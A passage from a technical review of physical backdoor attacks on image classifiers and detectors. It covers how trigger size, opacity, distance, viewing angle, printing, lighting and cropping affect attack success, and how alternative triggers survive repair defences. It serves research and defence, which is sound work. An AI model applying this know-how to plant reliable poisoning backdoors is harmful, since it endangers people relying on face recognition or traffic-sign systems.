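Pasquini and Böhme made a paired comparison to check whether stamped triggers predict the behaviour of real ones. They printed the square at several resolutions and mounted each print on a stiff backing with a handle. Eight volunteers, none of whom were in the model's training data, sat in front of a webcam in different places and lighting.

The software first took a photo of each volunteer without the trigger and stamped the digital trigger onto it in a chosen position. The volunteer then watched the live video on the screen and moved the printed trigger until it filled a red frame in the same position. The researchers repeated this with the trigger rotated, resized and shifted horizontally, vertically and diagonally. Each photo of the printed trigger had a digitally stamped counterpart with the same person, background and trigger position.

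The printed and stamped triggers had similar success rates under the same changes, whereas Liang and colleagues' stickers often failed completely. However, the red frame removed much of the uncertainty about position, size and angle that affected the stickers, leaving the effects of printing, lighting and the webcam. Eight people are also too few to reveal a modest difference in success rates.

The comparison may also slightly favour the printed trigger. A printed card is opaque, while the stamped version let 30% of the face show through, and the researchers had found in their own tests that a more opaque trigger works better. The card's greater opacity could therefore have masked some loss from printing and photography.

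The model was usually less confident in its answer when the trigger was a real, printed one. For one volunteer, this gap appeared with the trigger in its standard position. For another, the model's confidence in that position was the same for both versions and differed only once the changes became moderately strong. A system that accepts any top-ranked answer would count these cases as equally successful, but some of the printed triggers might have failed under a rule like Chen and colleagues', which required a probability above 85%.

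### Why a large trigger can tolerate larger shifts

A shift of two or three pixels is much larger relative to the width of a 3×3 patch than to that of a large square in a 224-pixel image. When a square w pixels wide moves sideways by d pixels, the share that still overlaps its old position is 1 − d/w. A 3×3 patch keeps a third of its area in place after a two-pixel shift and none after a three-pixel shift. A square 60 pixels wide keeps 95% in place after a three-pixel shift and would have to move 40 pixels to keep only a third.

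The larger image accounts for only part of this difference. A two-pixel shift is a sixteenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, which is equivalent to 14 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A 60-pixel square that moves by 14 pixels still covers 77% of its old position, because it takes up a larger share of the image. It also contains 3,600 pixels instead of nine, so plenty of evidence of the trigger remains even if many of them are lost.

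Overlap is only a rough guide, however, because the response depends on whether the pattern still matches. If the 60-pixel square were a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, a shift of one pixel would swap black and white almost everywhere while leaving 98% of the area in place. The same shift would change broad patches of colour much less. Changes in sharpness had little effect on the face model, which is consistent with a reliance on coarser features, although its eight-pixel peaks suggest some sensitivity to exact position.

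A trigger that covers a larger share of the picture can still fail when the image changes. In tests reported in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), a simple defence that shrinks and pads every image cut the success rate of a 7×7 patch, which covers nearly 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, from 98.99% to 9.42%. The 3×3 patch and the face trigger were also used in different networks trained in different ways, so size cannot explain the whole difference in how movement affected them.

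### Training with weak triggers and testing with strong ones

The experiments described so far each altered the trigger at test time on one trained model. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also varied the trigger used in training. They trained a separate model for each level of trigger intensity, their term for properties such as the size or opacity of a patch, and tested every model at every level.

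The results below are for a square patch on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. A model that ignores the trigger would still score about 10%.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

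A model trained on a faint patch also responds to a bold one, but a model trained on a bold patch misses a faint one. Lin and colleagues call this failure overfitting to the stronger trigger. A model must be sensitive to the patch to tell faint patches from clean images, so it detects bold patches easily. A model trained only on bold patches can be much less sensitive and still detect them. When the training patch had an opacity of 0.2, it was so faint that the model barely learned it, and making the patch bolder at test time did not help much.

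Size followed a similar pattern on the small CIFAR-10 images. For a model trained with a six-pixel-wide picture of a bomb as the trigger, the success rate was 91.6% at the same width and 92.5% at ten pixels, but only 55.0% at four pixels and 13.3% at three. This agrees with Pasquini and Böhme's finding that shrinking a trigger reduces its success more than enlarging it does. *A4O* (2025) also reports that success falls steadily as several kinds of trigger get weaker.

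Enlarging a trigger can make it fail. On 128-pixel face photographs, a flower trigger worked in 99.8% of images at its original width of eight pixels but in only 37.2% at 12 pixels. A model that ignored the trigger would have scored about 28%. A bomb trigger kept working until it was more than twice its original width, then dropped to 34.1% at three times the width. A Pokémon picture still worked 99.6% of the time at that size. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to how little the small and large versions overlap. The fine detail a network learns from a small flower may not appear anywhere in a large one.

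This asymmetry matters for physical triggers because printing, distance and haze mostly weaken them. A model trained on a fully opaque stamp may not respond to the weaker version a camera captures. Training with the best single opacity gave a lowest success rate of 10.61% across the tested opacities. Mixing patches at opacities of 1.0 and 0.1 in the training data, a simple form of training on altered triggers, raised that to 92.77%.

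This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' experiment, where opaque glasses in the edited training images worked better than faint ones. The number of poisoned images may explain the difference. At a 5% poisoning rate, Lin and colleagues had 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, while Chen and colleagues used no more than 200. With so few examples, Chen and colleagues' model may not have learned the faint glasses properly, as happened with the patch at 0.2 opacity.

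Lin and colleagues also tested real objects on models trained with stamped triggers. They used stickers of different sizes at different distances, and translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities in place of a blended pattern. Larger stickers and more opaque sheets activated the backdoor and smaller or more transparent ones did not, although success was generally lower than with digital triggers. The test was brief, but it suggests that the same asymmetry holds for physical triggers.

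### How far the trigger moves an image inside the network

Before an image classifier chooses a label, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, which the last layer divides into one region for each label. A working trigger moves images from their proper region into the target label's region, so a trigger can lose some of its strength and still work if it moves the image far enough to reach that region.

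Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimated the direction of this movement. They averaged the features of clean images, averaged the features of the same images with the trigger, and took the direction from one average to the other:

backdoor direction = (triggered average − clean average) / distance between the averages

They then moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images directly along this line, without adding a trigger to the pictures. The model's average probability for the target class started at about 7%. It rose to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger would have moved the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Moving them up to 50% farther did not lower it. The probability varied most between images at roughly 30% to 70% of the distance, where some had crossed into the target class's region and others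 had not.

This threshold fits the patterns in the earlier experiments. A slightly weakened trigger still moves the features of most images past the boundary, but the success rate drops sharply when the trigger is much weaker. A stronger trigger moves the features further than necessary, which does not reduce the success rate. The threshold may also explain how Pasquini and Böhme's printed triggers could succeed as often as stamped ones even though the model was less confident, if the printed triggers moved the features past the boundary but not as far beyond it. However, the test used only one type of network and a BadNets-style patch, and halving a patch's opacity does not necessarily halve the distance the features move.

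A trigger can also fail by moving the features in the wrong direction. This probably happened with the enlarged flower, because it was a stronger pattern in the picture but no longer matched the one the network had learned.

### Different patterns that activate the same backdoor

If an attack's success depends on where the input lies in the model's feature space, a pattern that looks nothing like the original trigger may also work. Abad and colleagues call such patterns alternative triggers and compare a backdoored network to a hash function, which maps many possible inputs to a smaller set of outputs. Nothing in backdoor training prevents two patterns from having the same effect, whereas cryptographic hash functions are designed to make it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output.

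The search for these patterns started with a clean image and adjusted its pixels over 200 steps. Each step made the target label more likely and pushed the features along the backdoor direction. No pixel could change by more than 32 levels out of 255. The experiments covered all 24 combinations of two networks, three image collections and four kinds of backdoor. The altered images reached the target class more than 89% of the time in 21 combinations, and between 63% and 80% of the time in the other three.

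The patterns also kept working after attempts to repair the model. After a repair method called BAN, the original triggers worked only 8 to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, but newly computed alternative triggers still worked 74 to 87% of the time. After another method, NAD, the original triggers worked 7 to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63 to 85%. The rates for the alternatives are lower than the "over 90%" that Abad and colleagues give in their introduction for alternative triggers after defences, but still far above chance.

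Some of these images may not use the backdoor, because they may be ordinary adversarial examples that would also fool a clean model. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and included the backdoor direction in their search to address it. But that direction mostly raises the score of the target class, so following it does not prove that an image uses the backdoor. Running the same search with the same limits on clean models would show how much the backdoor contributes, but their main results do not include this comparison.

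Alternative triggers are also poor evidence of whether a weathered sticker will work. The researchers computed a separate pattern for each image and each model and could change every pixel, whereas wear and lighting alter a sticker in ways that aren't chosen to activate the backdoor. When they instead altered images to get any wrong label, the target class was among the least common results. The backdoor region is not close to most ordinary images, so a random change will seldom lead there.

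### When a family of triggers stays close enough

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, asked whether an attacker could train a model on one trigger and later activate it with a family of triggers absent from training. They point out that Lin and colleagues changed only the size or strength of a known trigger, while the variants in *Lilith* can differ more freely. Their study assumes a data-only attacker, who has a substitute model and separate data but cannot see the victim's network.

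One explanation for why some changed triggers still work compares two quantities, anchor clearance and family reach. The anchor is the trigger used in training. Anchor clearance is the distance in feature space between images with the anchor and the edge of the target class's region. Family reach is how far images with other triggers fall from the centre of the anchor's images. Changed triggers work when their family reach is no larger than the anchor clearance.

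The mathematics is short. Let γ be the target class's lead over its nearest rival at the centre of the anchor's images. Let L be the most that any class's score can change per unit of distance in feature space, and let ρ be a variant's reach. Moving a distance ρ can lower the target's score by at most Lρ and raise a rival's by at most Lρ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Lρ. The target class is therefore certain to win if

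2Lρ < γ

The reach ρ is the distance between the centre of the variant's images and the centre of the anchor's, plus a radius that contains nearly all of the variant's images. Suppose γ is 6 and L is 1, so the limit is 3. A variant whose centre is 1.5 away and whose images spread by 1 has a reach of 2.5, so it is guaranteed to work on nearly all of its images. If its centre is 2.5 away, the reach is 3.5, and the variant may still work but is not guaranteed to. Feng and colleagues do not measure L for the whole network, so they use the rule to guide their design and cannot calculate exactly where a given trigger will fail.

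In their standard test, they poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the anchor then worked on 99.5% of test images. They compared several ways of choosing the unseen variants:

| Variants used at test time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Designed to produce features like the anchor's | 97.1% |
| Random, within a limited set of changes to the anchor | 75.0% |
| Random within that set, keeping only those with features like the anchor's | 93.5% |
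| Evenly spread samples from that set | 91.4% |
| Changes outside that set | 10.1% |

Selecting variants by their features raised the success rate from 75.0% to 93.5%, which supports the idea that success depends on position in feature space. However, Feng and colleagues list limited sampling, not feature selection, as the mechanism for the evenly spread samples, so choosing the right kinds of change may account for much of the success before any selection. Changes of the wrong kind left the model at chance level, even though the backdoor was intact.

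The designed variants also worked at least 90% of the time on average in all 75 combinations of five image collections, five networks and three poisoning rates. They stayed effective after digital flipping, noise, compression, resizing, partial covering and changes in brightness and contrast. But the patterns are faint, and printing and photographing them could easily erase them. Their largest change to any pixel averages about a tenth of the brightness range.

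The random variants are closer to a physical trigger than the designed ones, because the attacker cannot choose how a camera will alter the object. Their success rates also varied more, with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the designed family. But the random variants all came from a set of changes that suited the anchor, and weather or the angle of a passing car can alter a physical trigger in ways outside that set.

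## Distance, viewing angle and camera resolution

A physical trigger changes size and shape in the image whenever the camera or the object moves. These changes follow simple geometry, so anyone who knows the object's size and the camera's field of view can estimate how many pixels the trigger covers in the model's input. The model's response is harder to predict. A distant trigger can fail because the image no longer contains enough detail, or because the model learned the trigger at one size and does not recognise it at another.

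### The trigger's width in pixels

The usual starting point is the pinhole camera, a simplified camera in which light passes in straight lines through a tiny hole and lands on a sensor. The distance from the hole to the sensor is the focal length. Lines drawn from the edges of the trigger through the hole form two triangles of the same shape, one in front of the camera and one inside it. The width of the image divided by the focal length therefore equals the width of the object divided by its distance. With the focal length measured in pixels, this gives

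width in pixels = focal length in pixels × object width / distance

The focal length in pixels follows from the width of the frame and the horizontal field of view:

focal length in pixels = (frame width / 2) / tan(field of view / 2)

A camera with a frame 1,920 pixels wide and a 60° field of view has a focal length of 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. A 6 cm square facing this camera is about 100 pixels wide at 1 m, 20 at 5 m and 10 at 10 m. Its height shrinks at the same rate, so the number of pixels it covers falls with the square of the distance, from about 10,000 at 1 m to 400 at 5 m and 100 at 10 m.

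A trigger's size matters as much as its distance. At 17 m, the longest range in the video tests of *CIS-BA*, a metre-wide umbrella is about as wide in this frame as the 6 cm square is at 1 m.

The trigger's pattern also affects how far away a camera can resolve it. If the 6 cm square is a checkerboard with 20 cells on each side, each cell is five pixels wide at 1 m and one pixel wide at 5 m. At 10 m each cell is half a pixel wide, and the black and white cells blend into grey. A plain yellow square would still look yellow at that distance. These figures assume a perfectly sharp image, which real cameras seldom produce.

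### Shrinking the whole frame

Many classifiers accept only small images, often 224 pixels wide. If software shrinks the full 1,920-pixel frame to that width, the 6 cm square is about 12 pixels wide at 1 m, two at 5 m and one at 10 m. A one-pixel trigger will usually straddle several pixels and mix with the background in each. At 20 m the trigger covers at most a third of any pixel, so it tints that pixel no more than a stamp at one-third opacity would. Lin and colleagues found that models trained on an opaque patch often missed a faint one.

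A camera with more pixels does not solve this problem. Combining the two formulas with the shrinking step gives

width after shrinking = model input width × object width / (2 × distance × tan(field of view / 2))

The camera's resolution doesn't affect the trigger's width in the classifier's input, because the photograph is resized to fit that input. At 10 m, the trigger is about 21 pixels wide in a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide with the same field of view, but the classifier still receives one pixel. A larger trigger, a shorter distance, a larger model input or a narrower field of view would each make the trigger wider in the input. Zooming in from 60° to 30°, for example, slightly more than doubles its width.

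### Cropping the face or sign first

Other systems find the face or the sign, cut it out and scale it to the model's input size. In the face-recognition systems that Wang and colleagues survey, software also removes noise, aligns the face and normalises the image before passing it to the model.

On a traffic sign 60 cm wide, the 6 cm square would take up a tenth of the sign's width, so it would be 22 pixels wide in a 224-pixel crop of the sign at any distance. The table compares the two methods for the example camera, with all widths in pixels.

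| Distance | Trigger in the camera frame | Trigger after shrinking the whole frame | Sign in the camera frame | Trigger after cropping and scaling the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 12 | 998 | 22 |
| 5 m | 20 | 2 | 200 | 22 |
| 10 m | 10 | 1 | 100 | 22 |

Cropping restores the trigger's relative size but not the detail lost at capture. Up to about 4.5 m, the sign is more than 224 pixels wide in the frame, so the software shrinks the crop and the model gets all the detail it can accept. Beyond that distance, the software has to enlarge the crop by estimating pixels between the ones the camera recorded. At 10 m, it stretches ten pixels of trigger across 22, which makes the trigger the right size but blurred. A higher camera resolution increases the distance at which enlargement begins, to more than 9 m with the 4,000-pixel photograph.

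A plain coloured square should therefore remain effective after cropping at much longer range than a finely patterned one. The QR-like trigger that Liang and colleagues used in BadCLIP++ could lose its small cells long before the whole sticker became hard to see, but they did not measure success at separate distances.

Cropping can also remove or obscure the trigger. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes attacks on a household robot that uses DETIC to draw a box around each object and CLIP to label the contents of the box. The attack used a sticker with a misleading word, and CLIP had no backdoor. The robot picked the wrong object in 40 episodes and behaved normally in 19. The researchers attribute the failed attacks to viewing angle, objects in the way and poor visibility of the sticker inside the crop. A backdoor trigger would have the same problem, because a classifier cannot respond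 to a sticker that the box has cut off. However, a large coloured trigger does not have to be legible, so it might still have worked in some of those episodes.

### Turned, curved and partly hidden triggers

When a flat trigger turns sideways, its apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle:

apparent width ≈ head-on width × cos(angle)

At 0°, the trigger faces the camera. The square's apparent width falls to 87% at 30°, 71% at 45°, 50% at 60° and 17% at 80°. A square that measures 20 pixels across at 5 m becomes 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels high after a 60° turn. Moving it to 10 m instead would make it 10 pixels wide and 10 pixels high. The turn leaves twice as many pixels as the move, but it changes the trigger's proportions.

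Cropping usually does not undo this effect. If the trigger is on a sign, the whole sign becomes narrower with it. Software may stretch the narrow crop back to a square, which restores the proportions but not the lost detail, or it may add a border or include some background, which leaves the trigger narrow. Face-alignment software can level a tilted head, but when the head is turned, it cannot recover the side of the face hidden from the camera.

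Perspective also makes the nearer edge of a turned trigger taller than the farther edge. For a flat square of width w at distance d, turned by an angle θ, the ratio between the two heights is

(d + (w/2) sin θ) / (d − (w/2) sin θ)

At 1 m and 60°, the near edge of the 6 cm square appears only about 5% taller than the far edge. For a 60 cm sign at the same distance and angle, the difference is 70%, but it falls to 11% at 5 m. Perspective distortion therefore matters mainly for large triggers at close range, and the cosine rule is accurate enough for a small sticker.

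Curved surfaces bend the trigger away from the camera. A 6 cm sticker wrapped around a mug with a radius of 4 cm looks about 5.5 cm wide from straight ahead, with its left and right edges squeezed more than its middle. If the mug turns by 60°, about 15% of the sticker disappears around the side and the rest looks 2.8 cm wide. A flat sticker at that angle would be entirely visible and look 3 cm wide. At 90° the flat sticker disappears, while half of the curved one remains visible in a strip about 1 cm wide.

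Turning the head can also hide part of a trigger. If the head is treated as a cylinder facing the camera, a small sticker 50° around from the nose disappears when the head turns more than 40° in one direction and is face-on after a 50° turn in the other. An average over both directions would hide this difference. When someone wearing sunglasses turns, the nose and face hide one lens but more of one arm shows, so the model receives a different shape, not just a smaller one. Pasquini and Böhme's digital tests showed that hiding some parts of a trigger could do much more damage than hiding others. A ball avoids most of these problems because its outline is round from every side, although any visible markings still change.

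### Field measurements with fixed patterns

The most detailed measurements of distance and angle come from studies of object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) attacked the YOLOv5 detector with backdoors that either flooded its output with false objects or made it miss real ones. They controlled the training process and used a 10% poisoning rate. By default, the trigger was half transparent and took up one-eighth of the image's width and height.

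They then placed physical triggers in front of a camera. They varied the angle from 15° to 165° and the distance from 1 to 5 m, divided each range into five regions, and recorded 100 consecutive frames per region. These were the success rates for four fixed patterns:

| Varied | Pattern | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | Kitty | 14.68% | 64.29% | 92.94% | 61.90% | 14.76% |
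| Angle | Chessboard | 16.62% | 67.45% | 93.08% | 65.59% | 15.40% |
| Angle | Basketball | 15.01% | 54.83% | 94.95% | 60.27% | 14.29% |
| Angle | Random | 4.69% | 18.11% | 88.41% | 16.80% | 5.67% |
| Distance | Kitty | 52.43% | 84.26% | 24.10% | 3.93% | 0.00% |
| Distance | Chessboard | 54.09% | 82.79% | 31.72% | 4.86% | 0.00% |
| Distance | Basketball | 53.88% | 90.10% | 39.60% | 4.57% | 0.00% |
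| Distance | Random | 61.30% | 72.22% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The angle results are nearly symmetrical around region 3, which suggests that the pattern faced the camera there. If the five regions are equally wide, the pattern was turned about 60° from the camera at the centre of regions 1 and 5. At 60° a flat pattern still appears half as wide as it does face-on, yet no pattern worked in more than 17% of frames in either region. The patterns were still visible to the camera, so the low success rates are probably due more to their changed shape than to a shortage of pixels.

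The distance regions appear to run from near to far, and all four patterns worked better in region 2 than in region 1. This may be because the patterns had a fixed size in training, one-eighth of the frame's width, which a printed pattern matches at only one distance. With the example camera, a print 25 cm wide matches that size at 1.7 m, but fills more than a fifth of the frame's width at 1 m and only about 4% at 5 m. The model may therefore have failed to recognise an enlarged pattern at close range, as happened with Lin and colleagues' flower. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and poor focus at close range could also have contributed.

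The random pattern was much less reliable than the other three from the side and at middle distances, although all four had performed about equally well in digital tests. It may have relied more on fine detail, which distance and foreshortening would damage first, and only a physical test would have revealed this difference.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because consecutive frames are not independent. Counting successes in 100 frames also can't produce a rate of 14.68%, so the calculation must have included further averaging or more observations than the description suggests. But the decline with angle is too large and consistent across patterns and directions to be explained by rounding.

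The measurements are also specific to fixed patterns. When Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on varied images of a basketball instead, a real ball activated the backdoor over a much wider range.

### Lost detail or an unfamiliar size

A simulation helps separate the two reasons a distant trigger can fail. For *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), Qian, Ji and colleagues built 3D scenes containing people in T-shirts with a printed face as the trigger. The attack succeeded if the detector missed the person. They compared a clean detector, a baseline detector with an ordinary backdoor, and one trained with their own method. Their method scaled the trigger to the size of each person in the training images and also trained the detector on simulated disturbances.

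| Condition | Clean detector | Baseline backdoor | Backdoor trained with scaled triggers and disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0% | 91.66% | 100% |
| 7 m | 0% | 16.66% | 83.33% |
| 12 m | 8.33% | 12.50% | 79.16% |
| Facing the camera | 0% | 91.66% | 100% |
| Turned 30° | 0% | 20.83% | 75.00% |
| Turned 60° | 0% | 4.16% | 29.16% |

The baseline had nearly stopped working at 7 m, but the other backdoored detector still succeeded in 79.16% of cases at 12 m. The images must therefore have contained enough detail for a model to recognise the trigger, but the baseline had not learned to use it. A print 30 cm wide at 7 m would still be about 71 pixels wide in the example camera's frame, which is consistent with this explanation.

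In a separate digital test, Qian and colleagues compared triggers of a fixed size in pixels with triggers scaled to each person. The fixed sizes had success rates between 31.15% and 50.42%, while scaling had a success rate of 85.86%. Scaling is a simple way to imitate distance, because a person and the print on their shirt both look smaller from farther away.

The improved backdoor still worked in only 29.16% of cases at a viewing angle of 60°. Scaling a trigger does not simulate viewing it at an angle, so this result does not show whether the angled trigger contained too little information or the training images had not prepared the detector for it.

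Apart from rounding, all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/24, so each probably represents 24 images. If so, the baseline's 12.50% at 12 m is three missed people, compared with two for the clean detector. The baseline's trigger may have had almost no effect at that distance.

Qian and colleagues also printed the trigger on a T-shirt and recorded nine videos with a phone. The baseline made the detector miss the person in only 3 to 22% of cases, depending on the video. They report higher success at short distances and narrow angles, but the videos combine several conditions, so these figures cannot show how much of the failure was due to distance or angle alone.

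### Longer distances on traffic signs

More recent work includes tests at distances relevant to driving. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew a heart on traffic signs in ink that is invisible until ultraviolet light makes it glow red. They attacked two detectors and two vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. With a 60 cm sign 5 m from the camera, the trigger worked at least 94.23% of the time for every model and attack goal. The tests used 104 images.

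Success fell significantly when the camera was more than 20 m away. Yuan and colleagues explain that the sign itself is then too small to be recognized accurately. Their formula for the largest heart that fits safely on signs of different shapes gives a width of 10 cm on a 60 cm square sign. With the example camera, that heart is 33 pixels wide at 5 m and 8 pixels wide at 20 m, where the whole sign is 50 pixels wide. A decline is plausible at these sizes, although their phone would have produced different pixel counts.

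Yuan and colleagues argue that failure at long range does not reduce the threat, because a car acts on a sign only after getting close enough to recognise it. This is reasonable for an attack that makes a false sign appear, but less so for one that hides a real sign. The heart trigger is much smaller than the sign, so the model may read the sign from farther away than it can detect the heart. A car that stores earlier readings could then keep the correct one even if the trigger worked perfectly at 5 m.

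### What is known about classifiers

For backdoored image classifiers, no measurements published in 2025 or 2026 appear to separate attack success by both distance and angle. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier with printed stickers but report only one overall success rate for each attack. Lin and colleagues ran a brief sticker test but do not report success rates by distance.

The closest recent measurements on a classifier are for adversarial patches, not backdoors. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a test of patches placed along the edges of traffic signs. Researchers photographed the signs at different distances and angles and gave cropped images to a traffic-sign classifier. The attack succeeded less often as distance increased, but its success rate was similar across viewing angles.

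Cropping should have kept the patch at roughly the same relative size, so the decline with distance is consistent with lost detail. But an adversarial patch may depend on small differences in colour and shape that a simple backdoor trigger does not need. The stable results across angles are also weak evidence about backdoors, because the researchers designed the patches to withstand some real-world variation, whereas training a model on one static stamp includes no such variation.

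The detector results may not carry over to classifiers, partly because detectors often receive larger images. Qian and colleagues used images 640 pixels wide, in which the 6 cm square from the camera example would be about 33 pixels wide at 1 m, 7 at 5 m and 3 at 10 m. If a classifier shrinks the whole frame to 224 pixels wide, the square would be only about a third as wide, so the trigger could stop working at an even shorter distance.

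A classifier that receives a crop of the face or sign could recognise a distant trigger more reliably than a detector. Every crop has roughly the same scale, so the model does not have to recognise the trigger at many sizes. The steep decline with distance in *Detector Collapse* may therefore overstate the decline for such a classifier, at least until the crop becomes too blurred. The effect of angle is less likely to differ between the two, because ordinary cropping cannot reveal the hidden side of a face or restore detail lost to foreshortening.

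Attack success also means different things for detectors and classifiers. A detector outputs whether an object is present and where it is, and an attacker may want it to miss that object or report hundreds of false ones. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the target class ranks above every other label. The trigger has to outweigh the features of the real face or sign, but distance or angle may make those features less clear too. If they fade faster than the trigger, the target class could even become more likely. A 15% success rate on a detector turned well away from a pattern therefore cannot be used to estimate the success rate on a face classifier at the same angle.

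## Light, printed colour, blur and compression

A trigger can cover enough pixels in the model's input and still fail, because printing, lighting and the camera change the values of those pixels. A yellow square may print paler than it was in the file, look orange under a warm lamp and blur when somebody carries it past the camera. Ink and light mostly shift the whole trigger's colour, whereas blur, noise and compression remove its fine detail. A large, plain trigger has little detail to lose, so colour shifts may be the bigger risk for it.

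### Colours a printer can reproduce

A screen produces colours by emitting red, green and blue light, while printed ink absorbs part of the light that falls on it. The range of colours a printer can produce, its gamut, is smaller than the range an image file can store. Very bright, saturated colours tend to lie outside the gamut, so the printer replaces them with duller ones.

The paper also affects how a printed trigger looks. Printed white is normally no brighter than the bare paper. Absorbent paper and cotton let ink spread, which softens edges and flattens colours. Glossy paper gives deeper blacks but can reflect a lamp or window into the camera. The same file can therefore produce noticeably different triggers on two printers, or on one printer with two kinds of paper.

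A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), describes a common measure of this problem, the non-printability score. For each pixel in a pattern, researchers find the nearest colour that the printer can produce, then add up the squared distances:

non-printability score = sum over all pixels of (distance to the nearest printable colour)²

Suppose a pattern contains a green pixel with RGB values of 0, 255 and 0, and the nearest printable colour is 40, 190 and 60. That pixel adds 40² + 65² + 60² = 9,425 to the score. A yellow pixel of 250, 220 and 60 that prints as 245, 215 and 70 adds only 150.

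*DOEPatch* (2023) used this score to design adversarial patches, printed them 30 cm wide on white cotton T-shirts and found a similarity of 0.82 to 0.83 between the printed hues and those in the files. This figure compares the overall distribution of hues, not the colour at each spot on the shirt. The patches were also designed to print well, so an arbitrary trigger's colours could print less accurately.

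The list of printable colours in such a score is often generic. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, instead printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and used the measured colours to design adversarial decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. They compared these decals with others limited to an evenly spaced set of digital colours, keeping all seventeen recorded design settings the same. In simulation, the printer's colours made the attack stronger against three of six models that assign each pixel a class from a fixed list, but weaker against a model that accepts class names as text and against two of four object detectors.

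A printer's limited gamut need not weaken an attack if the attacker allows for it from the start. The same should be true of a backdoor, because the attacker can choose a trigger colour that prints well. Problems arise when the training images contain the trigger's original digital colour but the camera records the different colour that the printer produced.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested real printed decals and detected no effect. The upper bound on the success rate was 0.133, which is above the 0.121 measured in simulation, so the test could not show whether printing and photography had made the attack fail.

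### Choosing a colour and getting it wrong

In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) varied the colour of a backdoor trigger in federated learning, where several participants train one model together without sharing their images. Two of the ten participants were malicious and used an image-editing model to add the trigger, a black or white accessory, to photographs of faces. The backdoor made the shared model misjudge the person's hair colour.

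| Accessory | True and target hair colour | Black accessory | White accessory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black to blond | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Mask | Blond to black | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Sunglasses | Black to blond | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| Sunglasses | Blond to black | 96.6% | 93.0% |

White accessories worked better when the target class was blond, and black ones worked better when it was black. The differences are modest, and the 84.7% result has a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points, but all four comparisons show this pattern. A trigger's resemblance to the target class probably makes the model more likely to predict that class.

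*BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoored object detectors, replaced its usual blue square trigger with a green, red, yellow or multicoloured one. Success rates barely changed, although red and yellow can blend into traffic signs.

In both studies, the trigger had the same colour in training and testing, so the results show how much an attacker gains by choosing a good colour, but not what happens when the colour changes after training. Digital tests are better evidence of this. Li and colleagues' attack often failed when they darkened the grey pixels of a small patch, and Pasquini and Böhme's face model responded less as its trigger faded to grey.

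### How light changes the recorded values

Before a camera processes an image, each value it records is roughly a product of three things:

recorded value = light on the surface × share of light reflected × exposure

Exposure combines how long the sensor collects light, the size of the lens opening and the amplification of the signal. The formula applies separately to red, green and blue.

Suppose a trigger reflects 80% of the light and the sign behind it reflects 30%. If the camera is set so that a perfectly white surface has a pixel value of 250, the trigger records as 200 and the sign as 75, a difference of 125. If the light halves and the camera settings stay the same, the values fall to 100 and 37.5, and the difference to 62.5. The trigger is still about 2.7 times as bright as the sign. But the first layer of a convolutional network adds and subtracts weighted pixel values, so its response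 to the trigger's edge also roughly halves unless another step compensates.

Most image files reduce this effect because they store values on a curve that gives more of the scale to dark tones. A typical curve raises the recorded value to the power 1/2.2, so halving the light multiplies the stored value by about 0.73. Stored values of 200 and 75 would fall to 146 and 55, shrinking the difference from 125 to 91.

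An automatic camera usually responds to dim light by increasing the exposure, which can restore the original pixel values. However, a longer exposure causes more motion blur, and stronger amplification makes noise more visible. The camera sets the exposure for the whole scene or a chosen part of it. If someone wearing a trigger stands in front of a bright window, the camera may darken the picture to suit the window and leave the trigger nearly black.

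Bright light can also reduce contrast. In the first example, doubling the light would raise the sign from 75 to 150 and the trigger from 200 to 400, but an ordinary image file stores values only up to 255, so the trigger would be recorded as 255. The difference between them would fall from 125 to 105, and any pattern within the brightest areas would disappear.

Gloss also reduces contrast. A shiny surface reflects some light like a mirror, which adds to the light that gives the print its colour. If the cells of a black-and-white pattern record as 40 and 200 and glare adds 100 to both, they become 140 and 255, the maximum in an 8-bit image, and the difference drops from 160 to 115. Matt paper scatters the same reflection over a wider range of directions, so less of it reaches the camera from any one spot. Glare also moves when the camera or the person moves, so a glossy trigger could fail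 in one frame and work in the next.

### White balance

Light has a colour as well as a brightness. Compared with neutral light, a warm lamp might give the same amount of red, 80% of the green and half of the blue. The table shows how this lamp would change the red, green and blue values of a yellow note and a piece of white tape.

| Object | Neutral light | Warm lamp, no correction |
|---|---|---|
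| Yellow note | 225, 200, 50 | 225, 160, 25 |
| White tape | 250, 250, 250 | 250, 200, 125 |

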